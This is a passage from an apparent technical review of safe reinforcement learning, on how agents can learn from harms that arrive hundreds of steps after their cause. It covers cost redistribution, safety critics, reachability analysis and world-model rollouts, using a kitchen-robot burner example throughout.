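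The evidence is good but not conclusive. Because the swings were so large, the results for stopped training may depend on when the weights were frozen. The algorithm also updated its network every 20 steps from recent play and kept no store of old experience, so forgetting was especially likely. The experiment is weak evidence about delay, because the agent could avoid all of these catastrophes at the last moment. Saunders and colleagues deliberately left out cases such as losing a point in Pong, where the decisive mistake may come hundreds of frames earlier.

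Catastrophe attempts became rarer as the Pong agent trained. Early in training, they made up one observation in 166, but after 200,000 frames they made up only about one in 100,000. The person needed 0.8 seconds per observation, so labelling enough to find the 120 catastrophes the Blocker learned from took about four hours. Collecting the same number from an agent that had already learned to avoid the bottom of the screen would have taken about 110 days.

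### Why networks forget, and whether they still do

*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli et al., 2016) had already described the mechanism for deep Q-networks, which learn action values from a replay buffer. A large penalty works only while the buffer still contains the catastrophe. Once newer experience replaces it, training no longer keeps the predicted value of the dangerous action low, and the policy can return to that action. An unlimited buffer doesn't solve the problem, because catastrophes become an ever smaller share of the data. Even on a toy problem with one state variable and two actions, the paper's network kept returning to catastrophic states for as long as it trained.

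Recent experiments in a somewhat different setting show that neural agents still forget. *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained agents on four parking tasks in sequence, for 500,000 steps each. PPO lost earlier skills when the task changed. SAC, which learns from a replay buffer, kept them as long as the buffer held enough samples of the earlier tasks. Reversing the order of the tasks gave similar results. This fits Lipton and colleagues' account, in which a buffer delays forgetting but doesn't prevent it. *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still lists learning tasks in sequence among the major unsolved problems in machine learning.

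Some evidence, however, suggests that reinforcement learning causes little forgetting. *RL's Razor* (2025) compared it with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given answers, on language models and simulated robots. As accuracy on a new task rose, supervised fine-tuning substantially reduced performance on earlier benchmarks, while reinforcement learning left it nearly unchanged. But these benchmarks measure average performance, which would hardly change if an error went from one case in a million to one in 1,000. Later fine-tuning can also weaken a language model's safety guardrails. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) treats this as another case of forgetting and proposes a training method that better preserves them.

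The researchers changed the training task in the parking, benchmark and guardrail experiments. In Pong, the task stayed the same, but catastrophes disappeared from the agent's data as it learned to avoid them. The newer results make it plausible that current agents would also forget a rare catastrophe, but they don't measure whether this happens.

### When a catastrophe is easy to learn

Lipton and colleagues point out that an agent with a table of values never forgets what it has learned about its environment, even as its policy changes. A table has a separate entry for each state and action, so learning about housework can't overwrite the entry for the burner. The estimated risk in that entry can still fall if the robot keeps leaving the burner on without a fire. If any fire follows at once and the learning rate α is 0.1, one fire raises the estimate from near zero to about 0.1, a hundred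 times the true rate of 0.001. After 44 trials without a fire, the estimate is back below the true rate. Over many trials, it is too low about 96% of the time. Averaging all trials equally avoids this, but real tasks usually have far too many states for a table.

Agents also often cause harm frequently early in training, when they still behave badly. An agent can save those examples and keep learning from them. Ju and colleagues do this with falls, and Lipton and colleagues use saved examples to train a separate model that predicts danger. The Pong labelling took only four hours because the untrained agent attempted so many catastrophes. Saving examples works less well for the rare burner fire, since even a robot that always leaves the burner on needs an average of 1,000 episodes to produce one fire.

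If the danger is easy to recognise, a few examples may be enough. The Pong Blocker learned from 120 catastrophes and then blocked every catastrophe that several other agents attempted, including one agent that Saunders and colleagues had previously trained to seek the bottom of the screen. An unattended burner may be just as easy to recognise in a camera image. But the person watching Pong could see each catastrophe coming and label it immediately, whereas nothing visibly goes wrong in the kitchen until 300 steps after the robot walks away.

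## Can a late cost be spread back over the steps that led to it?

Recording a cost at step 40, when the robot walks away from the lit burner, would remove the delay, but the designer would have to know that unattended burners cause fires. Cost redistribution tries to remove the need for that knowledge. A model learns from complete episodes which steps predict later harm, then replaces one late cost with smaller costs on earlier steps that add up to the same total.

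### Charging each step with the change in a forecast

Arjona-Medina and colleagues introduced the technique for delayed rewards, under the name return decomposition. Their method, RUDDER, trains an LSTM, a neural network that reads a sequence step by step and keeps a memory of it. At every step, the network predicts the episode's total reward from what has happened so far. RUDDER then gives each step a reward equal to the change in the prediction from before that step to after it. If the last prediction is wrong, a correction at the end makes up the difference.

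The same procedure works for costs. In the certain version of the burner example, suppose the robot left the burner on in half of the recorded episodes. The table shows invented predictions for one episode. On all other steps the prediction stays the same, so the charge is zero.

| Event | Predicted total cost | Charge |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1: the robot starts work | 0.50 | +0.50 |
| Step 40: it leaves the burner on | 0.85 | +0.35 |
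| Step 140: smoke appears | 0.95 | +0.10 |
| Step 340: the fire starts | 0.98 | +0.03 |
| Correction | | +0.02 |
| Total | | 1.00 |

In an episode where the robot turns the burner off, the prediction might fall to 0.05 at step 40 and to 0.02 by the end. The charges are then +0.50, −0.45 and −0.03, and with a correction of −0.02 they add up to zero. The charge at step 1 is the same in both episodes, so it doesn't affect the choice. The charges at step 40 differ by 0.35 − (−0.45) = 0.80, so 80% of the fire's cost now counts when the robot decides.

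With perfect predictions, the expected charge for an action equals the change it causes in expected total cost, and the expected sum of all later charges is zero. An algorithm can then evaluate an action by averaging its immediate charge, without a long chain of critic corrections or noisy totals over the rest of the episode.

Useful predictions are hard to get early in the episode because late states often contain enough information to predict the total cost, so the network can ignore the action that caused it. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this the explaining-away problem. In the kitchen, a picture of flames at step 340 is enough to predict the cost exactly. To address this, they give the network the differences between consecutive steps. A burner that stays lit then adds no new information after step 40, so the network has to store the moment when the robot left it. But the flames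 still appear as a change at step 340. Training pushes the network to use the burner only because it also penalises wrong predictions at the steps in between.

One of RUDDER's test tasks puts an agent on a grid with a time bomb. The agent can run away at once, which earns a small reward on every step, or first visit the bomb and try to defuse it. Defusing works half the time and brings a reward of 1,000, but only at the end of the episode. In another task, the first two of 20 moves determine whether the agent earns 150 on the last move, and the correct moves bring an immediate penalty of 50. In 100 trials per setting, RUDDER learned both tasks faster than every other method in the comparison.

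RUDDER's advantage was smaller on 52 Atari games, where its final score was higher than PPO's in 29 and lower in 23. It did considerably better in four games that Arjona-Medina and colleagues selected for their delayed rewards. They acknowledge that LSTMs have trouble with very long sequences, and for Atari they trained the network on chunks of 500 frames. Prediction errors can also assign rewards to steps that had no effect.

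### Redistributing a stop signal

Gelo and colleagues apply return decomposition to safety costs in Redistribution-based Cost Inference (RCI). The agent learns only from a fixed set of recorded episodes. If an episode becomes unsafe, a supervisor marks the first unsafe step with a stop label and the recording ends there. This label is the only cost signal, so an episode's total cost C is 1 if it was stopped and 0 otherwise.

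An LSTM then learns to predict C. If Ĉ_t is its prediction after step t, the new cost of that step is:

c̃_t = Ĉ_t − Ĉ_{t−1} + δ_t

The prediction before the first step counts as zero. The correction δ_t is zero except at the final step T, where it equals C − Ĉ_T. Adding up the costs cancels all intermediate predictions and leaves Ĉ_T + (C − Ĉ_T) = C.

Redistribution doesn't change the total cost of any episode, so it doesn't change any policy's expected total cost. The same policies therefore meet the budget, and the Lagrangian J_R − λ(J_C − d) is unchanged for every policy and every λ. Gelo and colleagues conclude that redistribution changes neither the best policy nor the best multiplier.

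The theorem holds however bad the predictions are, even if the network always predicts zero and the whole cost stays on the final step. So it rules out one kind of harm but doesn't guarantee that redistribution makes learning easier. Gelo and colleagues expect redistribution to help because the cost critic can learn from non-zero costs throughout an episode instead of a single one at the end.

The training objective, as stated, measures only the error of the final prediction. It therefore does not solve the explaining-away problem, because a network that recognises flames, or a car that is much too close, can reach zero error without learning anything about earlier steps. In the driving examples, the LSTM did assign costs to steps before the violation, but the objective does not guarantee this.

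RCI was tested on two simulated tasks, with 5,000 recorded episodes for each. In the driving task, a car earns reward for speed on a busy highway, and a step is unsafe if the car comes within 0.2 units of another vehicle. In the other, a seven-joint robot arm reaches for a target and must keep its tip out of a spherical hazard region.

RCI and the three methods compared with it all used the same offline learning algorithm, which keeps the policy close to recorded behaviour and can add a learned multiplier. One of the three ignored costs, and another used the original stop labels. The third used a classifier and set the cost to the probability that a state and action came from an unsafe episode plus the probability that the supervisor stopped the episode at that point.

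Gelo and colleagues report that RCI reduced violation rates roughly fivefold across the two tasks. In the driving task, its return did not differ significantly from that of the policy that ignored costs (p = 0.35), but with only a handful of training runs, the test could easily miss a moderate drop in return. For each method, they tried several budgets, trained three policies per setting, then picked the policy with the fewest violations and evaluated it on 1,000 new episodes. The results therefore describe the safest policies each method produced rather than typical ones.

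Consistent with the theory, the critic trained on the original labels predicted almost no cost until the car was about to commit a violation, while the critic trained with RCI predicted a cost that rose gradually as the car approached other traffic. RCI kept its advantage whether the driving data came from trained policies, random actions or a mixture.

Label errors raised violation rates less for RCI than for the original stop labels or the classifier. In one test, Gelo and colleagues moved the stop labels by up to 15 steps in either direction. In another, they reversed the labels of a random 20% of episodes and placed the false stops at random steps.

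### Moving a cost changes its discounted size

The proof for RCI adds up costs without discounting, but Gelo and colleagues define their constraint with discounted costs and also discount during policy learning. Discounting makes a large difference when a cost moves many steps. With γ = 0.99, the same cost counts about 20 times as much at step 40 as at step 340. If a perfect model moved the fire's whole cost from step 340 to step 40, a budget of 0.01 would allow fires in only 1.5% of episodes instead of 30%.

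Spreading the cost can even make the budget impossible to meet. With the charges from the burner table, a robot that turns the burner off is charged 0.50 at step 1 and credited 0.45 at step 40. Discounting shrinks the credit more than the charge, so the discounted total is 0.19 instead of zero. The total is 0.75 for a robot that leaves the burner on. If the dataset and charges stay fixed, no policy meets a budget of 0.01, and λ would rise without limit even if the robot never caused a fire.

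It makes more sense to use the redistributed costs only for training the policy, and to update λ with the original, undiscounted cost of complete episodes. The alternative, scaling each charge to keep the discounted total unchanged, would leave only 0.049 of a cost moved from step 340 to step 40, the same amount that discounting would have left at step 40 anyway.

The budgets in the RCI experiments are hard to interpret. Gelo and colleagues took them from the 10th to 50th percentiles of the episode costs in the data. But with undiscounted stop labels, every episode has a cost of 0 or 1, so nearly every percentile is 0 or 1, and a budget of 1 rules out no episodes. Their policies behaved differently at the 10th, 30th and higher percentiles, which suggests that the budgets referred to some other measure of cost.

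Negative charges can make the expected future cost negative. After step 1, for example, it is −0.50 for a robot that always turns the burner off. Forcing the critic's predictions to stay above zero prevented a collapse in one experiment with ordinary costs, but here it would make the predictions wrong.

### Learning costs from verdicts on whole episodes

Other methods learn a new cost for each step from labels such as "safe" or "unsafe" on long stretches of behaviour, without trying to preserve the recorded total. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) presents one such method, called RLSF. An evaluator labels a segment of an episode unsafe if it contains any unsafe step. RLSF then gives every step the label of its segment and trains a classifier on these labels.

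The classifier assigns a cost of 1 to a state and action that occur more often in unsafe segments than in safe ones, and 0 otherwise. With enough data, it labels every unsafe step correctly but sometimes labels safe steps as unsafe, so it can only overestimate the cost. A policy that meets the budget under the learned cost therefore also meets it under the true one. Chirra and colleagues show that the overestimate is guaranteed to disappear only when each segment is a single step.

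In the certain version of the burner example, states with a lit, unattended burner occur only in unsafe episodes, so RLSF would assign them a cost, starting at step 40. In the rare version, 999 of every 1,000 episodes with an unattended burner are safe. RLSF would therefore assign those states zero cost, however many episodes the evaluator labelled. It would assign a cost only to the fire and to other states that occur mainly in episodes with fires.

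On seven of 11 benchmark tasks, RLSF came within about 80% of the best run with known costs. Chirra and colleagues used single-step labels on the Goal and Push tasks, which they call the most challenging, because the robot touched the small obstacles only briefly. They also used single-step labels in three additional driving scenarios, where an untrained policy behaved so badly that every long segment would have been unsafe. Labels covered whole episodes only in tasks that limited the robot's speed or position, where one can recognise an unsafe state without knowing what came before. Even there, RLSF was sometimes too cautious. On one such task with a simulated car, its average return was 9.4, compared with 14.3 for the best run with known costs.

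A verdict on a whole episode can also train the policy directly, without costs for single steps. But Low, Kumar and Sanner (2023) point out in *Safe MDP Planning by Learning Temporal Patterns of Undesirable Trajectories* that the standard gradient estimate makes every action in a rejected episode less likely, even if only a small part of the episode caused the rejection. After a fire, it would discourage 499 harmless or irrelevant actions along with the one that caused the fire.

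Low, Gong and Kumar (2026), in *TraCeS*, therefore split the verdict into scores for single steps. A recurrent network gives each step a score p_t between 0 and 1, and the product of the scores is the estimated probability that the episode has not yet violated the constraint:

P(no violation by step T) = p_1 × p_2 × … × p_T

A score of 1 means a step adds no evidence of a violation, and a score near 0 means it adds a lot. Because the scores are multiplied together and none exceeds 1, the probability can never rise, which fits the assumption that later good behaviour can't undo a violation. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so −ln p_t can serve as an ordinary cost. To make at least 90% of episodes acceptable, the algorithm limits the expected sum of these costs to −ln 0.9, or about 0.105.

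This limit on the average cost is stricter than the corresponding limit on the average probability that an episode is acceptable. Suppose the network gives a score of 0.1 both to leaving the burner on and to the fire, and a score of 1 to every other step. An episode with a fire then has an estimated probability of 0.01 of being acceptable and a total cost of 4.6. Under the limit on the average probability, the robot could leave the burner on in about 10% of episodes. Under the limit on the average cost, it could do so in only 2.3%. The limits differ because the average of a logarithm is never higher than the logarithm of the average, and the difference grows as the estimated probability that an unacceptable episode is acceptable gets closer to zero.

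Low and colleagues tested TraCeS on 12 tasks with episodes of 100 to 1,000 steps. An episode was acceptable if it contained at most 25 unsafe steps, but TraCeS was given neither this limit nor a record of which steps were unsafe. RLSF was given the limit, and PPO with a learned multiplier (PPO-Lagrangian) was given both. The table gives the average reward and true cost on four of the tasks.

| Task | PPO-Lagrangian: reward / cost | RLSF: reward / cost | TraCeS: reward / cost |
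|---|---|---|---|
| PointCircle1 | 46.6 / 21.5 | 41.9 / 1.6 | 43.2 / 16.2 |
| CarCircle1 | 18.3 / 23.5 | 14.3 / 33.8 | 17.4 / 11.3 |
| Ant | 3,313 / 14.4 | 2,221 / 5.8 | 2,885 / 19.5 |
| Walker2d | 2,682 / 10.3 | 2,798 / 0.3 | 2,211 / 24.1 |

TraCeS kept the average cost below 25 on all 12 tasks, while PPO-Lagrangian exceeded that limit on five. However, TraCeS earned less reward than PPO-Lagrangian on 11 of the 12. RLSF's code could run only eight of the tasks. TraCeS earned more reward than RLSF on six of those eight, and it used fewer labelled episodes on six. In a small study with human labels, a simulated robot stayed upright for the required 150 steps in 67% of trials with TraCeS and 50% with RLSF, though each figure comes from only 30 trials.

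In their main experiments, Low and colleagues labelled the episode so far at regular checkpoints, every 20 steps in eight tasks and every five steps in the other four. Checkpoints help locate a violation, but they would hide the cause of the burner fire. At step 320 nothing has burned, so the correct label is still "acceptable", and the product of the first 320 scores has to stay close to 1. The network would therefore have to assign the whole cost to steps 321 to 340. With a single label at the end, it could assign cost to step 40, but it could also fit the label by assigning cost only to the steps with flames.

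Low and colleagues also varied the spacing of the checkpoints and tried labels only at the end, but the underlying costs were immediate in all 12 tasks. In their results, the learned costs tend to peak near the step where the count of unsafe steps passes the limit. This is useful for finding when an episode became unacceptable, but the earlier unsafe steps contributed just as much to the total. For the burner, a peak at the moment of violation would be a failure because it would leave the cost at step 340.

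### Charging only for a new worst violation

When several robots carry a load together and it hits an obstacle, the cost has to be divided among robots as well as steps. *SafeDiSTL* (Zheng, Singh and Mangharam, 2026) measures how badly the team violates a shared constraint at each step, for example by how far the load overlaps an obstacle. It adds a cost only when the violation exceeds its previous maximum in the episode, by the amount of the excess. If the overlap goes from 0 to 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4, the costs are 0.1, 0.2, 0 and 0.1, which add up to the worst overlap of 0.4.

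SafeDiSTL divides a charge among the robots in proportion to how strongly a small change in each robot's action at that step would affect the worst violation in the episode. If the results for three robots are 3, 1 and 1, the first receives 60% of the charge and the others 20% each. The calculation follows the effects of an action through the rest of the episode, so it requires a differentiable simulator or many additional simulator runs.

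These sensitivities include delayed effects, but the charge doesn't move to an earlier step. If the fire in the burner example were the only violation, the charge at step 40 would be zero regardless of that step's sensitivity. The whole charge would fall on step 340 and depend on what each robot was doing then. Training would still need a cost critic to link that charge to earlier decisions.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues had rejected sensitivity analysis for RUDDER because it can miss actions that matter. Turning a burner off would prevent a fire, but if a slightly lower flame causes the same fire, the sensitivity to the burner setting is zero. SafeDiSTL also ignores the direction of an effect, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge, so a robot that pulls the load away from the obstacle can get as large a share of the cost as one that pushes the load into it.

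SafeDiSTL avoids the discounting problem in its multiplier by updating λ with the original, undiscounted cost of complete episodes. It uses the divided costs only to train the policy. Using the maximum has its own drawback, because after a bad violation the team can repeat it or commit smaller ones without adding to the cost.

Zheng and colleagues compared SafeDiSTL with MAPPO-L, a multi-agent form of PPO with learned multipliers. With one obstacle, three robots trained with SafeDiSTL delivered their load without a collision in 35.6% of episodes, compared with 7.0% for MAPPO-L. With three obstacles, the figures were 3.5% and 2.2%. In a traffic simulation, both methods largely prevented overload in the centre of the network, but SafeDiSTL kept 71% of the traffic flow of an unconstrained policy, while MAPPO-L kept 43%. MAPPO-L used ordinary per-step costs, so these comparisons combine the effect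 of penalizing the maximum with the effect of dividing the penalty.

### Sparse labels are not the same as late harm

The safety experiments with RCI, RLSF and TraCeS all withheld some information about costs, but none delayed the harm by hundreds of steps. A car that gets too close to another vehicle has usually steered or accelerated towards it shortly before, and a robot exceeds a speed limit on the same step as its unsafe movement. SafeDiSTL's traffic task comes closer to a delayed harm, because vehicles that enter the centre now can contribute to congestion later, but its costs are still assigned at the moment of overload.

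Gelo and colleagues came closest to testing delayed costs when they moved the stop labels by up to 15 steps. That shift is at most a twentieth of the burner's delay, and the dangerous approach to another car was still visible just before the violation. RUDDER's results come from delayed rewards rather than costs, and the agent had no safety budget to meet.

### Warning signs and causes

Gelo and colleagues state that RCI finds statistical associations, not causes, and so identifies risky situations rather than hazardous actions. Suppose that in the recorded data the robot switches on the extractor fan at step 20 in exactly those episodes in which it leaves the burner on at step 40. A perfect predictor of fires then raises its forecast at step 20 and doesn't change it at step 40, so the whole cost is assigned to switching on the fan. No method could determine from these data alone which action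 causes the fires, since the robot never does one without the other.

A policy trained on these charges might leave the fan off and the burner on. RCI's learning algorithm offers some protection because it stays close to the recorded behaviour, in which the robot always turned the burner off when the fan was off. An agent that explores lacks this protection but can discover the mistake. If it leaves the burner on with the fan off and a fire follows, the forecast stays low until the fire, and the full cost is assigned to step 340. After a few such fires, a retrained model can shift the charge from the fan to the burner.

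The correction in RUDDER and RCI cancels a false penalty for the fan in every episode that ends safely. RLSF and TraCeS have no such correction. If they mistakenly penalize the agent for the fan, the penalty recurs until new labels change the model, even if the agent always turns off the burner.

When fires are rare, even a perfect model moves almost none of the cost to an earlier step. Suppose again that the robot leaves the burner on in half its episodes, and that 1 in 1,000 of those ends in a fire. The correct forecast is 0.0005 at the start and 0.001 after the robot walks away. In an episode with a fire, step 40 is assigned a cost of 0.0005 and step 340 is assigned 0.999.

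These small charges would still be useful. Turning the burner off lowers the forecast by 0.0005, so the charges for the two choices differ by 0.001, which equals the risk of a fire. This difference appears in every episode instead of one in 1,000. But the model first has to learn that the burner affects the risk of fire. Learning this would reduce the average squared error of its forecasts by only 0.05%, and a dataset of 5,000 episodes, as in the RCI experiments, would contain two or three fires to learn from.

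## Can the agent foresee harm before it becomes unavoidable?

Cost redistribution works backwards from a recorded harm to the steps that led to it. An agent can also learn to predict when harm will become unavoidable and try not to reach that point. In the version of the burner example where harm is certain, that point is step 40, when the robot walks away, so the delay disappears. The designer only has to specify what counts as harm, but the agent has to learn which states are irrecoverable.

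### The viability kernel

Massiani and colleagues base their theory of penalties on the viability kernel, the set of all viable states, from which some policy can avoid harm forever. It is the largest safe set, because a system that leaves it comes to harm within a finite time. Irrecoverable states are those outside the kernel that are not themselves harmful.

A rule that only forbids stepping into a harmful state takes effect too late, because an agent outside the kernel eventually has no permitted action left. At step 339, every action the robot can take leads to a fire at step 340. A rule against leaving the kernel applies at step 40, when the robot can still turn the burner off.

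The definition doesn't allow for degrees of risk, which is a problem when outcomes are uncertain. If avoiding harm means avoiding it with certainty, a robot that leaves the burner on is outside the kernel even if a fire rarely follows. If turning the burner off also carries a 1% risk of scalding somebody, the robot has no safe action. Many methods therefore estimate the probability of harm.

### Safety critics that block actions

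A safety critic predicts the chance that an action will lead to harm later. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, train one for tasks in which harm ends the episode. Its target is 1 in a harmful state. In any other state it is:

Q(s, a) = γ_s E[Q(s′, a′)]

Here s′ and a′ are the next state and action, and γ_s is a separate discount factor for safety. With γ_s = 1, Q is the probability that the current policy ever causes harm.

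SQRL draws several actions from the policy and discards those whose predicted risk exceeds a threshold ε. If all of them exceed ε, the agent takes the least risky one. Blocking risky actions avoids having to choose a large enough penalty. With an accurate critic and a suitable threshold, the robot turns the burner off whether the shortcut is worth 5 units or 5,000.

In SQRL, the agent first trains on an easier task where failures are tolerable, then moves to a harder one with the critic in place. A simulated four-legged robot that had learned to walk at 0.3 metres per second fell about 5% of the time while learning to walk at 0.4 with the critic, and about three times as often without it. In a task where a hand had to rotate a cube, SQRL dropped the cube least often, but an agent without the critic performed the rotation better.

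*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna et al., 2020) replaces risky actions instead of choosing among the policy's proposals. A task policy pursues reward, and a recovery policy, trained to minimise predicted risk, takes over whenever the task policy proposes an action whose predicted risk exceeds the threshold. The critic that predicts risk and the recovery policy are both first trained on recorded examples of harm. The recordings for one task, in which a robot had to pull out a block without toppling its neighbours, contained 20,000 steps, 363 of them violations. The researchers had steered the gripper towards the block and added noise to make accidents likely.

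Thananjeyan and colleagues measured the ratio of successes to violations during training. Recovery RL's ratio was 2 to 20 times as high as the next best method's in simulation, and three times as high on a real surgical robot avoiding obstacles.

These safety critics looked only a few steps ahead. An action that leads to certain harm k steps later has a predicted risk of γ_s^k, so the filter blocks it only if:

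γ_s^k > ε

In the Recovery RL experiments, γ_s ranged from 0.5 to 0.85 and ε from 0.05 to 0.35. With these settings, even a perfect critic would have blocked guaranteed harm at most two to eight steps ahead, depending on the task. With γ_s = 0.99, the burner's predicted risk at step 40 is 0.049, so the filter would block the shortcut only if the threshold were lower than that. In the rare version, the risk is 0.001 even without discounting, so every threshold used in these experiments would allow the shortcut.

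Thananjeyan and colleagues found that with a high discount factor, the critic predicted risk across so much of the state space that safe and unsafe states became hard to tell apart. One likely reason is that the critic estimates risk under the current policy, whereas the viability kernel depends on the best available policy. If a clumsy policy will eventually hit a wall from anywhere in the room, an undiscounted critic correctly assigns a high risk to the whole room. Srinivasan and colleagues describe a related problem with old training data, in which a cautious action looks dangerous because a reckless policy acted next. To avoid this, they train the critic on episodes in which the filter was already active.

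A warning is of little use once harm is unavoidable. In the block task, the recovery policy was already in control at 95% or more of the violations. Thananjeyan and colleagues find this encouraging, because the critic had predicted danger and its prediction could have been used to call a human supervisor. But these violations include cases where the critic predicted danger too late for any policy to recover. On the real robot, the recovery policy was never active when a violation occurred, so the critic had given no effective warning.

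SQRL's safety proof avoids this difficulty by assuming that in every harmless state, some action can lead to another harmless state. In a deterministic environment, this assumption rules out irrecoverable states.

### Recording the worst point on a path

The choice of threshold matters even when harm is close. *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision* (2021) compares learned safety values with the true ones for a simple moving object. SQRL's critic largely identified the safe states, but its accuracy depended heavily on the threshold. The other method in the comparison comes from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a branch of control theory in which zero is the natural threshold.

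Each state has a margin ℓ, which is positive when the state is harmless and negative when it is harmful. For a car, it could be the distance to the nearest obstacle minus a minimum distance. The reachability value V is the lowest margin on the path ahead, assuming that the agent follows the policy that keeps this minimum as high as possible. Without chance, it satisfies:

V(s) = min{ℓ(s), max_a V(s′)}

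If V is negative, harm is unavoidable. The states where it isn't negative form the viability kernel.

If the margin is −1 during a fire and 1 otherwise, the value is −1 at every step from 41 to 340, so neither the delay nor anything in between weakens the fire's effect on the value. Minor harms don't add up. A hundred bumps into furniture, each with a margin of −0.1, give a value of −0.1, far from a fire's −1.

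Learning this value from experience is harder, because the equation doesn't guarantee that a critic's errors shrink with each round of updates. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* traces the usual remedy to work by Fisac and colleagues in 2019, who added a discount factor:

V(s) = (1 − γ)ℓ(s) + γ min{ℓ(s), max_a V(s′)}

*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, explains that this change guarantees convergence to a unique solution. But it also brings the dilution back. In the burner example, the discounted value k steps before an unavoidable fire is:

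V = 1 − 2γ^k

With γ = 0.99, this value is negative only in the last 68 steps before the fire. At step 41 it is 0.90, so the state looks safe. Making the fire's margin more negative corrects the sign, but for a delay of k steps its size must exceed 1/γ^k − 1, which is about 19 when k = 300. The same expression appears in the penalty bound for rewards between 0 and 1. Raising γ to 0.998 would also correct the sign, and in practice algorithms often raise γ towards 1 during training.

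*Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) criticises some recent discounted formulations for changing the meaning of reachability in this way. It proposes an update that has a unique solution and preserves the boundary between safe and unsafe states. Numerical experiments confirmed that the boundaries match.

When outcomes are random, one version of the equation assumes the worst possible disturbance at every step. It treats a fire with a probability of 0.001 exactly like a certain one, and it would also rate turning the burner off as unsafe if that could scald somebody. Another version averages the next value over possible outcomes. Even without discounting, leaving the burner on then has a value of 0.998, compared with 1 for turning it off. Both values are positive, so the sign doesn't indicate the risk of a rare fire.

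### Carrying the warning back faster

Even with a suitable discount factor, the usual update moves information about harm back only one step at a time. *λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li et al., 2026) instead takes the worst margin over a random number of recorded steps, sometimes including the critic's prediction at the end. The average number of steps is 1/(1 − κ), or 100 when κ = 0.99, although the recorded data limit it in practice. Here κ works much like the trace parameter introduced earlier. The λ in the method's name is this parameter, not the multiplier.

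The one-step method needs γ below 1 to converge but close to 1 to be accurate. Chen and colleagues can meet these two requirements with separate parameters. The probability of including the critic's prediction shrinks as the number of steps grows, which guarantees convergence without discounting the margins.

The critics were tested on a humanoid robot with a fixed walking policy. In simulation, each episode began with a random disturbance that pushed the robot towards an unsafe state. If the robot later fell or hit an obstacle, the test measured how early the critic had predicted the violation, as a share of the time from the start of the episode until the violation occurred.

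| Test | One-step updates | Multi-step updates, κ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, flat ground | 22% | 99.98% |
| Simulation, rough ground | 22% | 98% |
| Simulation, moving obstacles | 23% | 99% |
| Real robot, pushed | 62% | 81% |
| Real robot, balls thrown at it | 14% | 74% |

These results show that one-step updates can miss most of the available warning time even when the training data contain many accidents. The critic predicted what one policy would do, so the results don't show that the robot could have escaped. The harms were also fairly near in time. In simulation, capping the number of steps at 50 instead of 200 made almost no difference, so the tests give little evidence about delays of several hundred steps.

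Looking further ahead also wasn't always better on the real robot. In the pushing test, κ = 0.5, an average lookahead of two steps, gave the earliest warnings, at 84%. Chen and colleagues suggest that long-horizon critics rely on predictable movements, which noisy sensors make rare. The longer horizon did help with the balls, which followed smooth paths that a motion-capture system could track.

### Imagining the next ten steps

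The multi-step method needs recordings of what happened after a dangerous state. A world model, a learned predictor of the next state from the current state and action, can generate such sequences without causing real harm. Thomas and colleagues built an early method of this kind, SMBPO, around their penalty bound. It repeats four steps:

1. The agent plays an episode and stores it.
2. Several neural networks learn from all stored data to predict the next state.
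3. Starting from stored states, the algorithm imagines ten steps under the current policy, using a randomly chosen network for each step. If an imagined state is harmful, the agent receives the penalty prescribed by the bound.
4. The critic and policy train on a mixture of 10% real and 90% imagined steps.

The experiments used four robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator. Three had to move forward without falling, and the fourth, HalfCheetah, had to do so without its head touching the ground. Thomas and colleagues removed the usual bonus for staying upright so that the task reward didn't already encode the safety goal. SMBPO's returns were similar to or better than those of Recovery RL, SQRL and two multiplier methods, and it caused far fewer violations. It also caused fewer violations than the same algorithm without a penalty.

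The competing critics used low safety discount factors, so they gave little weight to distant harms. At a discount factor of 0.6, a harm 20 steps away has a weight of about 0.00004. Risk thresholds further reduced how far ahead the blocking methods, Recovery RL and SQRL, could detect harm. The last column of the table below applies the earlier blocking condition to a perfect critic.

| Robot | Safety discount factor | Risk threshold | Furthest certain harm that triggers the filter |
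|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.6 | 0.3 | 2 steps |
| HalfCheetah | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2 steps |
| Ant | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 steps |
| Humanoid | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 step |

SMBPO simulated ten steps ahead and used a discount factor of 0.99, so part of its advantage may come from a longer horizon rather than from the world model.

The theory behind SMBPO covers a more cautious algorithm than the one Thomas and colleagues tested. Under certain conditions, it guarantees safe actions if the models' predictions always include the true next state and the agent plans for the worst predicted state. In practice, the researchers averaged over the models because planning for the worst case was too conservative and appeared to hinder exploration.

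In the burner example, a ten-step imagined rollout from step 40 ends at step 50, long before the fire. A rollout from step 330 does reach the fire, but the critic's prediction of it still has to propagate back through the 290 steps to step 40.

### Why not imagine three hundred steps?

A world model uses its own prediction as the input for the next one, so its errors compound. After a few steps, the predicted state may also be unlike anything in the training data, which makes further errors more likely. Thomas and colleagues tried predicting 5 and 10 steps ahead, and 10 worked slightly better. They point out that a longer horizon is more likely to cover the time between an irrecoverable state and the harm, but also lets more error build up.

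Suppose a model has a 1% chance on each imagined step of wrongly switching the burner off. After 10 steps, the burner is still lit in 90% of imagined futures. After 300 steps, it is lit in only 5%, so the model almost always predicts that the fire won't happen. Reducing the error to 0.1% per step raises that figure to 74%, so the model needs an error rate about ten times lower to be useful over 300 steps.

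Recent methods that work from camera images face the same limit. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) learn reachability values inside a world model. In their example, a robot arm lifts an open bag of sweets by the bottom. If it pulls too fast, a spill becomes unavoidable before any sweets fall out. A classifier learns to recognise visible spills, and the reachability value identifies the earlier states from which a spill is unavoidable. When the value falls too low, a safety policy takes over.

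The method reduced failures by 63.6% compared with the robot's original policy, which was trained by imitation. In a simpler driving task, Nakamura and colleagues limited each imagined sequence to 25 steps to keep the model from drifting too far from its training data. They also warn that any assurance applies only to the model's representation of the world.

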